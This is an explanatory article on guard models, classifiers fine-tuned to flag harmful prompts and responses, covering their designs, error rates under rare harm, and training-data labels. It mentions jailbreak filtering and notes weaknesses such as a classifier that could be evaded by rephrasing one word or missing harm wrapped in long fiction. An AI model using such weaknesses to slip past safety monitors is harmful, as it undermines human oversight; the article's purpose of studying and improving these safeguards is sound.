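# Guard models: foundation models fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and how well they generalise

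## What a guard model is and how its errors are counted

A guard model is a large pretrained model that developers have trained further to detect harmful content. It labels text, or in some versions images, with a category such as "safe" or "unsafe", and often gives the kind of harm involved. Companies use guard models to filter what goes into and out of chatbots and other AI systems, and can also use them to screen what people post online.

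A guard model starts as a foundation model, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The language model GPT-3 was one of its examples. One way to adapt such a model is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of a single task so that the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) shift to suit that task. For a guard model, the examples are pieces of content labelled as harmful or not. Guard models are also called "guardrail models" or "safeguard models". *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dedicated classifiers that check prompts and responses against a safety policy, the written rules on what counts as a violation. The usual alternative is to instruct a general-purpose model, which has not been specialised for moderation,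 to do the same job.

### Where the check happens

A guard model can read the user's prompt before the AI system answers, so that a flagged request never gets a reply. This is called prompt classification. It can also read the system's answer, with the prompt as context, before the user sees it, which is called response classification. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes one widely used guard model, Llama Guard 3. The model takes a user prompt and, optionally, the assistant's response. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes from a list of 14 hazards that ranges from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. A fixed list of harm categories like this is called a taxonomy.

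Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested their guard model as a filter between users and a language model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4%.

The third place is a social platform, where people write for other people and there may be no AI system involved. A post can combine text with several images, and the platform sets its own rules for what is allowed. Some teams also run guard models over stored conversations to choose which ones human reviewers should read.

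### From toxicity scores to guard models

Toxicity scorers came before guard models. The best known is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017 to help websites and newspapers moderate comments. It estimates the probability that readers will find a comment toxic, insulting or threatening, and by 2021 it was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to check their models' output and clean their training data, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw said it will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026, a few weeks from now, because of lower demand for a standalone tool. OpenAI meanwhile built its own moderation model, which fits the definition of a guard model above. Markov,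 Zhang and colleagues described it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), presented at a conference in 2023. They replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight small classifiers, one per category of harm, and fine-tuned the whole model on public text, synthetic text and OpenAI's own traffic.

In December 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* (2023) that these tools made poor filters for chatbots because none separated the user's side of a conversation from the AI's, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not fine-tune them, and the underlying models were small. They instead fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompt-and-response pairs, with a different instruction for each side of the conversation. Later families mostly differ in what they added.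 WildGuard (June 2024) covered disguised requests and recognised refusals. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) came in three sizes and gave a probability for each type of harm. IBM's models, which Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues introduced in *Granite Guardian* (December 2024), also flag answers that the retrieved source documents do not support. In October 2025, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) added a middle label, "controversial", support for 119 languages and dialects, and a version that checks a response while the AI system is still writing it. The two newest models differ in whether they read a policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a yes-or-no question about any stated rule, together with a text or an image. The model that Ovalle, Proud and colleagues released in November in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reads no policy, because it learned one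 fixed set of 14 categories in training.

### How an input can differ from the training data

Developers normally test a guard model on held-out data, which are items they kept out of training. These items may still share the training set's source, style and annotators. Out-of-distribution items come from a source, or are of a kind, that the training data did not contain, and results on held-out data are a poor guide to how well the model classifies them.

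Markov and colleagues found that a model trained on public and synthetic text scored only 0.086 at detecting self-harm content in OpenAI's real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall (both defined below). When they added 60,000 labelled samples of that traffic to the training set, the score rose to 0.621. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer texts that often contained worked examples for a language model to imitate.

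An input can differ from the training data in its wording, format, language or medium, or in being a prompt rather than a response. A prompt type is a kind of input that differs in any of these ways.

Differences in wording are the least visible. The same harmful request can be made directly or disguised as a story or role-play. Rao and colleagues tested existing open guard models on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts and found that they did decently on direct requests but struggled with disguised ones. Grammar also matters. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish classifier mainly on statements and then tested it on commands such as "write how to". Two standard changes to training each raised the score on held-out data that resembled the training data but lowered it on the commands, so a developer who checked only the held-out data would have chosen the model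 that did worse on commands.

Prompts and responses differ because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly supply them. A harmful question can get a harmless refusal. Posts on a platform resemble neither prompts nor responses, which affects some of the field's standard tests. OpenAI's public test set consists largely of text from the open web, so *ShieldGemma* could use it for comparison only by treating each text as a model's answer to an empty prompt.

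An input's format can be a single message, a long conversation, the log of an AI agent that calls tools and reads the results, or a policy document with an item to judge against it. Developers have tended to build a separate guard model for each format. To test one small model on all of them, *UniGuard* (2026) had to compare it with different specialised models for chat messages, agent logs and written policies.

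Guard models vary widely in the languages they cover. All of Llama Guard's original fine-tuning data were in English, as were about 95% of the samples used to build OpenAI's model. Ovalle and colleagues still intend their model for English only. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data.

A medium is text, image, audio or video (papers often say "modality"). Labelled data are scarcer outside text, partly because developers can ask a language model to write unsafe sentences but have no equally easy source of unsafe pictures. About 4.5 million of the roughly 54 million samples used to train Shieldstral involve images.

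These differences can also combine. If a guard model was trained on single English text prompts, a screenshot of a group chat in Hindi differs from its training data in medium, language and number of speakers.

However, a guard model may score low on new data because the people who labelled the test defined harmful content differently, not because the model failed to generalise. Ovalle and colleagues had two general-purpose models check ten public test sets against their own policy, and both models agreed that about 16% of the original labels conflicted with it.

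### Counting errors when harm is rare

Most guard models produce a score, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harm and also flags more harmless content. (Whether a score of 0.8 really corresponds to an 80% chance of harm is a separate property, calibration.) For any one threshold, four numbers describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
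- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here on a scale from 0 to 100. It is high only when both are high.

Recall is calculated only from the harmful items, and the false positive rate only from the harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it also depends on their relative sizes.

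In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts were unsafe. At that rate, 10,000 posts would include 270 unsafe posts and 9,730 safe ones. A guard model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 243 of the unsafe posts and miss 27. It would also flag about 487 of the safe posts. Only 243 of the roughly 730 flagged posts would be unsafe, a precision of about 33%.

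Now give the same guard model a test set that is half harmful and half harmless:

| | Platform, 2.7% harmful | Balanced test, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 270 | 5,000 |
| Harmful items caught | 243 | 4,500 |
| Harmless items | 9,730 | 5,000 |
| Harmless items flagged | about 487 | 250 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 33% | 95% |
| F1 | 49 | 92 |

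The classifier is the same in the balanced test and on the platform, but the share of harmful posts differs. It flags 90% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones, so a harmful post is 18 times as likely to be flagged. In the balanced test, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, the odds that a flagged post is harmful are therefore 18 to 1. On the platform there are 36 harmless posts for every harmful one, so the odds fall to 18 to 36, a one-in-three chance. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the literature on it back to 1980.

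Catching 90% of harmful items while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones is reasonable for a current guard model on chatbot traffic, if a little generous for prompts. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, the model of Ovalle and colleagues caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses on their own test, and no other model they tried caught more than 67% of either. The 2.7% share of harmful posts is less certain because it comes from 27 posts out of 1,000. If the true share is between 2% and 4%, precision is between about 27% and 43%. Markov and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's traffic, where 3.4% of random samples contained undesired content.

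Single categories of harm are far rarer than harmful content as a whole. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, or 4 in 10,000. A detector for self-harm alone, with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, would raise about 500 false alarms for every three or four real cases it caught.

Whether a precision of 33% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a moderator reads each one, about two of every three reviews are wasted, which may be tolerable. If the platform deletes them automatically, it removes 487 harmless posts to stop 243 harmful ones. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 2.5% for half of the flags to be right, and below 0.3% for nine in ten.

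Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The guard model in the example classifies 94.9% of the posts correctly, while a program that never flags anything would score higher, at 97.3%.

Researchers still have good reason to build balanced sets, because a random sample of 1,000 posts contains so few harmful ones that catching or missing a single one changes recall by almost four percentage points. They therefore collect harmful items on purpose, and a little under half of the prompts in Llama Guard's dataset are harmful. Such a set measures recall well, but its precision and F1 hold only for its own mix of harmful and harmless items. Anyone who knows a model's recall, its false positive rate and the share of harmful content on their own service can calculate the precision to expect there.

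F1 means little on some test sets because so many of their items are harmful. In the Polish set that Górski and colleagues used, 97% of the items count as crime. They calculated that a program that flagged every item as crime, and never flagged any other category, would score 91 on F1 pooled over all five categories. Thresholds tuned on that set caused every safe text to be flagged as crime.

Converting results from a balanced test to a real service also assumes that the test's harmless items resemble harmless traffic, and often they do not. Rao and colleagues deliberately included benign prompts that look dangerous, like "How to kill a Python process?", which should make their test harder than ordinary chatbot traffic. Other test sets may be easier than real traffic. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false positive rates in production may differ from those they measured, and advise teams to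 set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

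## How a foundation model is made to return a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model writes a sentence by running repeated forward passes and adding one token to the text after each.

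Developers turn a foundation model into a classifier in four main ways. They can train the model to write a label, compare the values it gives to two possible answers, attach a small classifier to its activations, or train it to write out its reasoning before the label.

### Writing the label

Llama Guard receives a single text containing an instruction, the list of harm categories with their codes, the conversation to judge, and a description of the expected answer. It then writes its verdict and the codes of any categories violated. Because the list is part of the text, a developer can edit it without changing the model's parameters. Inan and colleagues designed the model to accept other taxonomies this way, with or without a few worked examples.

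The generative version of Qwen3Guard works the same way but writes a longer answer. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it gives a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe), a harm category and, for responses, whether the AI system refused. This design is the easiest to build because developers can use ordinary fine-tuning without changing the architecture. To get another kind of verdict, they add a line to the answers in the training data.

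The cost is time, since every token of the answer needs another forward pass. Zaratiana and colleagues timed four guard models on the same graphics processor, an Nvidia A100, with one text at a time:

| Model | What it writes | Time for a 64-token text | Time for a 1,024-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | several labels | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | several labels | 421 ms | 454 ms |
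| ShieldGemma-27B | "Yes" or "No" | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | nothing | 26 ms | 73 ms |

Qwen3Guard-8B takes only 60 ms longer on a text 16 times as long, so it spends most of its time writing the answer. Halving the model's size saves almost no time. ShieldGemma-27B is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard-8B, yet on short texts it is five times as fast because it writes a single token. The three larger models ran in a standard research library, and software built for heavy traffic would probably narrow these gaps.

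When a guard model writes its verdict as text, a program also has to extract it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, extracted Qwen3Guard's labels by pattern matching. This method finds no verdict if the output doesn't follow the expected format.

A label also has no degrees, though Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label helps a little by giving the operator two settings. The operator can count it as unsafe (strict) or as safe (loose), and the choice has a large effect on F1. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the 8B model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The order reverses on Aegis, an Nvidia test set with stricter labels, where the model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

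### Comparing "yes" with "no"

Shieldstral gives a finer score by stopping before the model writes anything. Its input has a fixed opening instruction and three fields: the context and strictness of the review, one yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself. After a single forward pass, the program looks up the values that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token, z_yes and z_no. *Shieldstral* defines the score as:

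s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is −0.8. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so s = 3.32 / 3.77 = 0.88. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the content counts as a violation.

The score s depends only on the gap between the two values, because the formula can be rewritten as s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))). Here the gap is 2.0. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero and a threshold of 0.9 to a gap of about 2.2, so an operator who chose 0.9 to reduce false alarms would let this item through.

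The formula leaves out every other token in the vocabulary. That is reasonable only if the model has learned to answer with one of these two words, so the developers trained it against the full vocabulary. Without safety fine-tuning, the underlying model, Ministral-3B, flagged no violations in their test of fine-grained categories.

Each pass answers one question, so an operator who wants separate verdicts on 14 categories needs 14 passes, whereas Llama Guard can list all the relevant codes in one answer. The passes can share little computation because the question comes before the content, and in a model that processes text from left to right, the content's activations depend on the text before it. The operator could instead ask one broad question, such as "Is this content harmful?", but would then not learn which rule the content broke.

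The operator also has to track whether "yes" means harmful or safe. About 30% of the image question templates were inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so a high score on those means the image is safe.

### Small encoders

In the third design, a small network turns the activations directly into a verdict without using the vocabulary, much as OpenAI's moderation model did with its eight classifiers. The underlying model can then be an encoder, which produces activations but does not write text. Encoders are often much smaller than the models behind Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, and each token's activations can reflect the text after it as well as the text before it.

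GLiGuard, by Zaratiana and colleagues, has 0.3 billion parameters. Its input lists the tasks and their possible labels, then a separator, then the text to judge. One kind of marker precedes each task and another precedes each label. During the forward pass, the activations at each label's marker incorporate information from the label and the text. A small two-layer network then converts these activations into one score per label. For an either-or task, such as safe or unsafe, the model picks the label with the highest score. For harm categories, it picks every label with a probability of at least 0.5.

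In this way GLiGuard can judge safety, detect refusals, and check 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass. These verdicts can conflict, so the developers had to choose how to combine them. By default, a text counts as unsafe if the safety task labels it unsafe or if any harm category applies. Compared with the safety task alone, this rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, and by 3.2 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests meant for attacking AI systems. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI's test set. When jailbreak labels could also flag a text, the drop on OpenAI's test set grew to 6.1 points.

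Each extra trigger can only add flags, so it can raise both recall and the number of false alarms. The default rule still improved the average over the five prompt tests by 0.7 points. On a platform where harm is rare, the same rule could easily lower precision.

The design that makes GLiGuard fast also makes it worse at interpreting text. It flagged the harmless fragment "Like a gun?" as violence and missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. Although the labels are part of its input, its developers trained it on only one set of labels and left tests with other sets to future work.

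Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use an encoder to show which words led to a verdict. Their guard model, LEG, comes in sizes of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters and has two outputs. The first is the verdict. LEG gives each token a weight, uses the weights to average the tokens' activations, and passes the result through a single linear layer that classifies the prompt as "safe" or "unsafe". The second output comes from another linear layer, which processes each token separately and marks the words that make the prompt unsafe. The two outputs share the encoder and are trained together.

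The 86-million-parameter version takes 8.3 ms per prompt and the 304-million-parameter version takes 14.6 ms on an Nvidia H100, which is faster than the processor in the table above. Both classify only prompts, and the researchers tested them almost entirely in English.

To check whether the marked words affect the verdict, Islam and Surdeanu hid them and ran the classifier again. On Aegis 2.0, a later version of the Nvidia set, hiding the top marked word cut the larger model's F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three cut it to 37.8. So the verdict depends on the marked words, as it must if they are to explain it. It may depend on them too much, since a user could evade the classifier by rephrasing one word. The test can't fully separate reasonable from excessive dependence, because a request to "kill" someone is less clearly harmful once "kill" is hidden.

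LEG's accuracy also depends on the source of its training data. The researchers trained it separately on three datasets and tested each trained copy on all three. On each test set, the 304-million-parameter model scored 6 to 20 points higher when trained on data from the same source than when trained on data from either of the other two.

### Classifiers on a larger model's activations

An encoder is cheap partly because it is small. Another way to save effort is to take a large general-purpose model, leave its parameters frozen, and train only a small classifier on its activations. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built such a guard model, SIREN, in four steps:

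1. They run labelled texts through the frozen model and average each layer's activations over all the tokens.
2. For each layer they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero.
3. They keep the activations with the largest weights. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one setting kept just 571 out of 32,706.
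4. They scale each layer's share by how well its probe did on validation data, so that the worst layer counts for nothing, and train a small network on the combined result.

On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B this meant training 14 million parameters, which took six hours on one processor.

The probes also show that the most useful single layers are in the middle of the model rather than at the end. Jiao and colleagues suggest this is because the middle layers represent meaning, while the last ones turn it back into a prediction of the next word. If so, designs that use only the end of the model discard useful information. Combining the layers raised F1 by about 8 points over the best single layer.

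SIREN on Qwen3-4B had an average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items) of 86.7 over seven test sets, against 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B, which starts from the same model. But Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven datasets and used Qwen3Guard as released. That difference alone could account for the three-point gap, given LEG's results on training and testing on the same source.

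A better test is Think, a set of reasoning texts written by AI models, which SIREN did not train on. On Think, the version of SIREN built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the Llama Guard of the same size by an average of 11.2 points. However, the Qwen team made Think from prompts in the test portion of BeaverTails, and SIREN had trained on the training portion, so it had probably seen similar kinds of request before, though not in this format.

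Jiao and colleagues also report that an ordinary guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN. Their formula includes the computation for writing a four-token answer but seems to leave out that for reading the 128-token input, which both kinds of guard model have to do. With the reading included, the difference falls to a few per cent. SIREN is still faster, because an ordinary guard model has to write its answer one token at a time, while the input can be read all at once.

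SIREN saves much more computation when it uses the activations of the model already answering the user, because the only extra work is running the small network. The developer needs access to those activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not give. SIREN must also be retrained for each new model, because the activations it selects are specific to one model. So far it answers only "safe" or "harmful", without a category. A follow-up, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), extends the use of internal activations to the logs of AI agents.

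### Judging a response while it is being written

Many chatbots show their answer word by word. A guard model that waits for the full response either delays the whole answer or lets the user read harmful text before the check is finished. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore adds small classification layers, separate ones for prompts and responses, and gives a verdict after every token of the response, based on all the text so far. Because the model reads from left to right, it can keep its earlier calculations and process only the new token. An encoder that reads in both directions would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

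The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the loss of accuracy, compared with the version that writes labels, as "modest". Some loss is hard to avoid, because the first half of a sentence often doesn't show how it will end.

False alarms are a further problem. In its comparisons, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if the streaming guard model triggers at any point, so a 500-token response gives the model 500 chances to be wrong. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless responses of that length would trigger one. The true figure would be lower because verdicts on neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Even so, a streaming guard model needs a much lower false-alarm rate per token than a model that judges the whole response once needs per response.

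SIREN can also judge a text while it is being written, by averaging the activations of the tokens so far. On the unsafe texts in Think, it caught more cases than Qwen3Guard's streaming version at every point that Jiao and colleagues checked, although they had trained it only on complete texts. The comparison used only unsafe texts, so it doesn't show how often either model would interrupt a harmless answer. Smaller models did better than larger ones at this task in both families, and Jiao and colleagues offer no firm explanation.

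### Reasoning before the verdict

The last design spends more time on each item. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that accept text, images, video and audio. Given a user's request and the AI system's response, the models write a step-by-step analysis, then give one verdict on the request and one on the response.

Few datasets contain such analyses, so the researchers had larger models write them. For text, images and video, the main teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of the larger student. The researchers gave the teacher each item with its correct labels and told it not to mention that it had them. A second model checked whether the reasoning was consistent and complete, and the teacher revised the faulty steps. The researchers discarded items that still failed after three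 attempts. They then fine-tuned the student on 181,000 samples to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdicts.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a formula rewards the better ones. The researchers first sampled eight answers for each training item and kept only the items where some answers were right and others wrong. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing about accuracy when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

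The reward is:

R = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the request plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the response. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are right and the answer has more than 250 tokens. For an answer of L tokens it is then 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. Some examples:

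| Answer | Accuracy | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right, 200 tokens | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both right, 500 tokens | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both right, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One right, any length | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither right, any length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning models tend to keep writing after they have reached the right answer, and the length penalty is meant to discourage this. It applies only to correct answers, because penalising long wrong answers too would reward the model for stopping early on difficult items, where longer reasoning might help.

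The length penalty never exceeds 0.4, so a long answer with two correct verdicts always scores at least 0.6, more than any answer with only one. If the maximum penalty were above 0.5, a long but fully correct answer could score less than a half-correct one.

With this formula, the 7B model's average output fell from 280 to 177 tokens, while F1 rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on prompts and from 71.8 to 72.9 on responses. When Zhu and colleagues left the penalty out, F1 was about the same (86.1 and 73.1), but the outputs stayed at 280 tokens. So reinforcement learning raised F1 by about one point, and the penalty shortened the outputs by more than a third with little effect on F1.

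Even so, generating 177 tokens takes 177 sequential forward passes, while Shieldstral needs one. Published timings don't always show this difference. Islam and Surdeanu list 27 to 36 ms per input for an earlier, text-only GuardReasoner and 59 ms for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, even though GuardReasoner is at least as large and writes out its reasoning. They took the two figures from different papers, and the discrepancy most likely arises because the original researchers ran the models differently.

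Some developers let the operator choose when the model reasons. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 safety model has a reasoning setting, which *Shieldstral* turned off for standard harm categories and set to high for custom policies. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard takes its verdict from the first token it writes and adds an explanation only on request. This is fast, but the explanation can't improve the verdict because it is written afterwards.

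A moderator who reads GuardReasoner-Omni's analysis can see which parts of a video or message it mentions, and can reject a verdict that rests on a misreading. But the analysis may not show how the model reached its verdict. The student learned from explanations that the teacher wrote already knowing the answer, and the second-stage reward depends on the format, verdicts and length, but not the reasoning. Islam and Surdeanu similarly object that the earlier GuardReasoner's reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. Their own test hides the marked words, but there is no equally simple way to test a paragraph of argument.

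## Training data and the labels in it

A guard model of any design learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples. Four public datasets are often used to train and test these models. Rao and colleagues built WildGuardMix alongside WildGuard. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from Nvidia that companies may use in commercial products. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of questions and answers, and *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) consists of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo.

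| Dataset | Size | Where the text comes from | Who or what labelled it | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 training items, 1,725 test pairs | Mostly GPT-4 and other language models | GPT-4 for most training items, three people for each test pair | Kappa of 0.55 on prompts and 0.50 on responses (test set) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 prompts and prompt-response pairs | Existing prompt collections, with answers from two language models | 12 annotators, plus three language models for responses | About 74% |
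| BeaverTails | 99,734 distinct pairs | Questions written to provoke harmful answers, with answers from the model Alpaca-7B | More than 70 crowdworkers | 81.7% |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 prompts | Users of the Vicuna chatbot demo | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 96.1% in a trial |

The BeaverTails paper reports 333,963 question-answer pairs, but this total includes each pair once for every annotator who labelled it, and all the pairs come from 16,851 questions. Only about 2% of WildGuardMix's training items are prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

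The percentages in the last column are hard to compare, because annotators agree more often by luck when nearly everything is harmless. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 87% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. For ToxicChat, kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.71. For BeaverTails, where 55% of the labels are "unsafe", it is about 0.63. Both calculations assume that the reported percentages compare pairs of annotators. WildGuardMix's test set has lower values than either, probably in part because many of its requests are disguised. A guard model can therefore be right when it disagrees with these labels.

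### A harmful question with a harmless answer

The definitions of harm also differ between datasets. ToxicChat's annotators took their definition from research on offensive language and labelled attempts to trick the chatbot separately. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics. Aegis 2.0's annotators could mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution", which leaves each developer to decide whether those items are safe.

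Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and the AI system declines and suggests a helpline for addiction. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the question and answer together carry any risk. This exchange is therefore labelled safe, because the answer removes the risk posed by the question. The annotators of Aegis 2.0 also judged whole exchanges, but they would label this one unsafe because it contains a harmful request.

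Ghosh and colleagues later split that single label into one for the prompt and one for the response. The prompt keeps the label of the whole exchange. If that label is "unsafe", three language models vote on whether the response is harmful too, so the refusal in the example would count as safe. Under this rule, an innocent question that drew a harmful answer is also labelled "unsafe". Ghosh and colleagues justify this by arguing that a prompt which solicits a harmful answer should itself count as unsafe.

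A developer who pools two datasets without noticing that they label the same kind of item differently trains the guard model on contradictory labels.

### How Shieldstral's developers combined the datasets

Shieldstral's developers dealt with such conflicts by making the definition of harm part of the input. *Shieldstral* describes about 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million involving images. Each sample pairs a text or image with a question, and one harmful text can appear with several questions, so there are fewer distinct texts than samples. The developers also duplicated samples with the answer "yes", changing the wording each time, because "no" samples were more common.

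A separate procedure for each public dataset converts every item to Shieldstral's three input fields: the instruction, the question and the content to judge, called the document. For example, if annotators had tagged a prompt and its response as violent, the two texts become the document, the question is about violence, and the label is "yes". Each procedure draws the instruction and the question at random from a pool of paraphrases and varies the layout of the document, which may mark the speakers with brackets, with tags or not at all. This should keep the model from depending on one phrasing or format.

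The instruction also states how strict to be. Collections of jailbreaks get strict instructions, general safety and hate-speech data get moderate ones, and datasets about the quality of responses get lenient ones. Two datasets can then label the same borderline text differently without contradicting each other. However, strict wording appears mostly with jailbreaks in training, so the model could learn to associate that wording with jailbreaks rather than to flag more borderline content of every kind. The published ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the method) do not vary the strictness wording.

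Many "no" samples come from pairing a harmful text with a question about a category its annotators did not choose. This works only if the annotators tagged every category that applied. A threat containing a racial slur is both hateful and violent, and if its only tag is "hate", the question about violence is wrongly labelled "no". To catch such errors, the developers had another language model check the labels, both for harm in general and for each category, and removed every sample whose label did not match the model's output.

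The 4.4 million generated samples teach finer distinctions. A language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a sibling, meaning a neighbouring category in a tree of 11 broad classes and 73 narrow ones. It rewrites the text to violate the target category but not the sibling, and writes a question about each. In one published example, the rewritten text praises a plan to wait until some people are asleep and "set the whole place on fire". The target is physical violence. If the sibling were kidnapping, which is the neighbour of physical violence in Shieldstral's test categories, the samples would look like this:

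| Question about the same text | Category | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Does it encourage physical violence? | Target | yes |
| Does it describe a kidnapping? | Sibling | no |
| Does it involve violence or physical harm of any kind? | Broader class above the target | yes |

Since the text is the same each time, the model can get all three right only by using the question. A model that had only learned to recognise harmful text would answer "yes" to all three.

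Adding the generated samples raised F1 on fine-grained categories from 61.1 to 84.4 but lowered it on Aegis 2.0 from 88.5 to 87.1. The developers reversed part of that drop by blending the model's parameters with those of a version trained only on public data and, to a small extent, with those of a general-purpose model.

For images, the developers varied the questions instead of the content, producing about 2,000 phrasings. They took safe examples from ordinary image collections. A model that reads both images and text then removed mismatched pairs, with a looser threshold for the rare images that broke a rule.

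### Errors inherited from the labelling model

When one model labels the training data for another, the second model can learn the first one's mistakes. Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for WildGuardMix against human votes on 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. Some of the remaining 18% must be close calls or human mistakes, given how often people disagree with each other about responses.

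The pattern of GPT-4's labelling errors matters more than their number. If the errors were random, correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones for every kind of item, and a guard model could learn the right rule. But if GPT-4 consistently mislabelled one kind, such as harmful answers that come with a warning, the guard model would learn to make the same mistake. The test set might not reveal this, because Rao and colleagues checked it by running GPT-4 over the items and re-examining those where it disagreed with the annotators, which would have missed any mistake that both made.

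Rao and colleagues labelled the real users' prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which classed 944 as harmful and 944 as benign. Lin and colleagues had found that the 2023 version of this tool caught 11.7% of toxic prompts on ToxicChat. If it did as badly here, about 60 of the 944 "benign" prompts would be toxic by ToxicChat's standard. That would matter little among 86,759 items, but it would distort the small part of the data that comes from real users.

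Errors can also spread from one dataset to another. WildGuard's licence prevented Ghosh and colleagues from using it to label responses, so they chose the three models and accompanying instructions whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's labels, so the response labels in Aegis 2.0 partly reflect how GPT-4 labels harmful responses. Even so, guard models trained on the three models' labels classified responses substantially better than those trained on the labels for whole exchanges.

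Removing disputed labels, as Shieldstral's developers did, has a similar drawback. It removes real mistakes, but also items that the annotators labelled correctly and the checking model got wrong. Those are likely to be the subtle cases, so the remaining data are easier and agree more closely with the checking model's labels.

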